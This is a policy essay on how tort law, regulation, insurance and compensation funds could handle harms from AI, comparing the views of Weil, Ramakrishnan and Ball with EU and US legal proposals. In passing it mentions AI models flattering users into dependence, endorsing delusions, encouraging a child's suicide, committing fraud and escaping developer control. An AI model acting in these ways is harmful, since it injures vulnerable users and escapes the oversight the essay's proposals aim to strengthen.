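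Weil's proposal is mainly a way of dealing with sudden disasters. Gradual harms produce many small injuries, but few would work as warnings. Making a chatbot better at recognizing suicidal users might save lives but would do nothing for graduates whom employers no longer hire, so EP would be close to zero. Emotional dependence is a partial exception, because a less flattering chatbot might protect both the few users who become seriously ill and the many who become a little lonelier. But loneliness is not a legal injury, and Weil accepts that tort law cannot deal with harms it does not recognize, such as election interference. He told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that lawsuits suit concentrated harm and that a tax may be better for pollution.

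The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill called *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable if an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths in a year would count. But an AI model that contributed to 60 deaths a year for twenty years would never reach the threshold for deaths, despite a total of 1,200.

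### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks courts should keep negligence as the main rule. He points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover harm from a model that escapes during an internal test or is stolen, whereas negligence can cover both.

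Negligence also lets a jury consider a model's benefits to people who never paid for it. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps people defend networks as well as attack them. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm from the attacks without crediting the developer for the defense, which could keep a useful model off the market. Weil would rather subsidize such benefits directly than let developers make others bear the risks.

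Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can weaken the incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm chooses among three safety programs. The table shows each program's cost plus the developer's expected loss, in millions of dollars, assuming a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable care.

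| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program because it loses everything in a disaster however careful it was. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program, which frees it from liability. Neither rule leads it to choose the comprehensive program, which is best for society. If juries required that program, the developer would go back to the basic one, because the $200 million cost is more than it could expect to lose by taking no precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer significant reason to adopt either of the stronger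 programs, but these figures support him only on the advanced one.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about AI behavior that nobody could have predicted. Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover it, because no precaution would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior unpredictable. His reply is convincing for a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, but less so for a slow harm, where each conversation may look harmless.

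Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law in two ways. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by endorsing a psychotic user's delusions, the jury could infer the developer's carelessness without further evidence. Developers would also have a duty to prevent some financial and emotional injuries, such as those caused by a model that commits fraud. Neither change would help the student whose essays got worse, because the chatbot did what she asked.

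He worries most that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers and reporting them, much as fear of lawsuits led DuPont to postpone research on PFOA. Liability can even favor a riskier kind of release. A developer that lets anyone download its model keeps no record of how people use it, so the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

Such secrecy may do more damage with AI than it did with chemicals, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that would be sued. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent auditors, but doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to govern AI. He now considers regulation urgent because dangerous capabilities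 have begun to appear.

### Regulation first, or contracts?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) concluded that if policymakers had to choose between regulation and tort law, regulation should probably come first. They thought tort law could fill the gap until Congress acts and supplement regulation afterwards. Tort law can adapt to each case, and an industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. But it deals poorly with harm spread over many victims.

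Weil replies that regulators cannot write rules for making advanced AI safe, because nobody knows how. Liability leaves the problem to the developers, who know most about it. This is a good reason not to rely on regulation alone for sudden disasters. The two sides largely agree that tort law falls short for harms such as election interference, so the case for regulation is stronger there.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, objects to broad tort liability. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that American software flourished partly because its makers were hard to sue, and that judges, not voters, created most of modern product liability. He compares tort suits to a casino in which a few people win large sums. Under his alternative, AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, setting out who pays if something goes wrong. Companies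 that took part would get a shield against tort claims.

A reader replied that bystanders have no contract with the developer. If a careless developer injures a bystander, somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it more easily than the bystander. Ball's contracts could include payments to third parties, but the bystander would have no say in the amount. Contracts would also do little about slow harms, since neither side can price a danger that nobody has noticed yet. Ball accepts that contracts would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

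### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological injuries. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

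Under the directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but people whose injuries are slow to appear have 25 years. Even 25 years would be too short for many people with mesothelioma. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as the wages workers lose when AI replaces them.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of certain safety duties caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

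The United States has no federal law on AI liability. California passed two relevant laws in 2025. One stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted on its own, and the other lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Three federal proposals would go further:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress.
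- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Its sponsors have published only an outline.

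The CLAIM and SAFE AI proposals target accidents like the July breaches. They would not obviously help a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, because she is not a third party.

Federal law could also block some of these claims. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Weil (2025) criticized the ban in *The Case for AI Liability* because it could leave a regulatory vacuum. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel those laws.

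More recently, Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would set "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could require more (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

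A federal safety law could displace state lawsuits even if Congress did not intend it to. After the Supreme Court's Roundup ruling, a developer could argue that federal approval of a model rules out state claims that the model was unsafe. Weil wants any new law to include a clause that expressly preserves tort claims.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company more easily than thousands of losses at once from a fault in one widely used model.

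Some insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and some newer insurers test a customer's AI system before setting a price. But the amounts are small compared with the possible harm. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. At $10 million per death, $300 million would cover 30 deaths. Weil told Filan in 2024 that the largest liability policies were for about $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at the same rate.

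Compulsory insurance would therefore work best for harms of moderate size. It is also hard to combine with the punitive damages Weil proposes, because some states, including California and New York, generally do not let companies insure against them.

Many liability policies last a year and cover only claims made during that year, so an insurer selling one in 2026 has little reason to charge for an illness that will lead to claims in 2046. Older policies often covered any injury that occurred while they were in force, whenever the claim arrived, which is how asbestos claims cost insurers so much. A law requiring this kind of cover would give insurers a reason to worry about slow harms, but they might refuse to sell it.

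### Tools that could act earlier

A court order can stop a dangerous practice before anyone is injured, so it does not depend on whether the developer could pay for the harm in twenty years. The difficulty is proving that the danger is serious and imminent. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model. There would have to be an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

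Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. No gradual harm would meet the test. Courts can sometimes act against less dramatic dangers under existing law, but they still need evidence that a particular feature is likely to cause an injury the law recognizes.

Some states let people who have been exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. The tests can also produce evidence that later plaintiffs need, as the DuPont health study did. A court could order a chatbot company to pay for regular mental health checks for the teenagers who use its product most. Annual checks for 100,000 of them at $200 each would cost $20 million a year.

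But no blood test can detect weaker judgment, and many courts refuse to award the cost of medical monitoring to people without symptoms. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court denied a railroad worker a lump sum for future tests, even though he had worked amid asbestos dust.

A fund financed by a levy can pay people without proof of which developer harmed them, and can keep paying after a developer goes bankrupt. Since 1978, an American tax on coal has financed payments to miners with black lung disease when no mining company can be made to pay. The tax has not covered the cost, so the fund has had to borrow billions of dollars from the government. Asbestos trusts also ran short, but they had no continuing source of income.

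A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying larger shares. If a developer caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $20 billion, a company that posed a quarter of the remaining companies' total risk would owe $7.5 billion of the $30 billion shortfall. Each company would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

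A fund still has to decide which injuries qualify and whether AI caused them. It also deters harm only if safer companies pay less into it. AI harm has no standard unit like the ton of carbon dioxide used to set a carbon tax. The Oxford proposal would estimate risk from measures such as computing power and revenue, so a company that made its chatbot less addictive might not pay any less.

**Settlements with auditors.** An auditor like the one in Meta's settlement can see internal data while a product is still in use, so it can find problems years before a lawsuit would. The agreement can also cover new versions of the product. Keeping the auditor independent is harder. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the groups that test the big AI companies' models were founded by former employees of those companies, that some founders may still own shares in them, and that the groups depend on the companies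 for access. A settlement could guarantee access and bar auditors from owning shares.

But the states got an auditor for Meta only after gathering enough evidence to take the company to trial. For gradual AI harms, such evidence may be missing. A legislature could require audits without waiting for a lawsuit, or adopt Ramakrishnan's extra damages to give developers a reason to hire auditors themselves.
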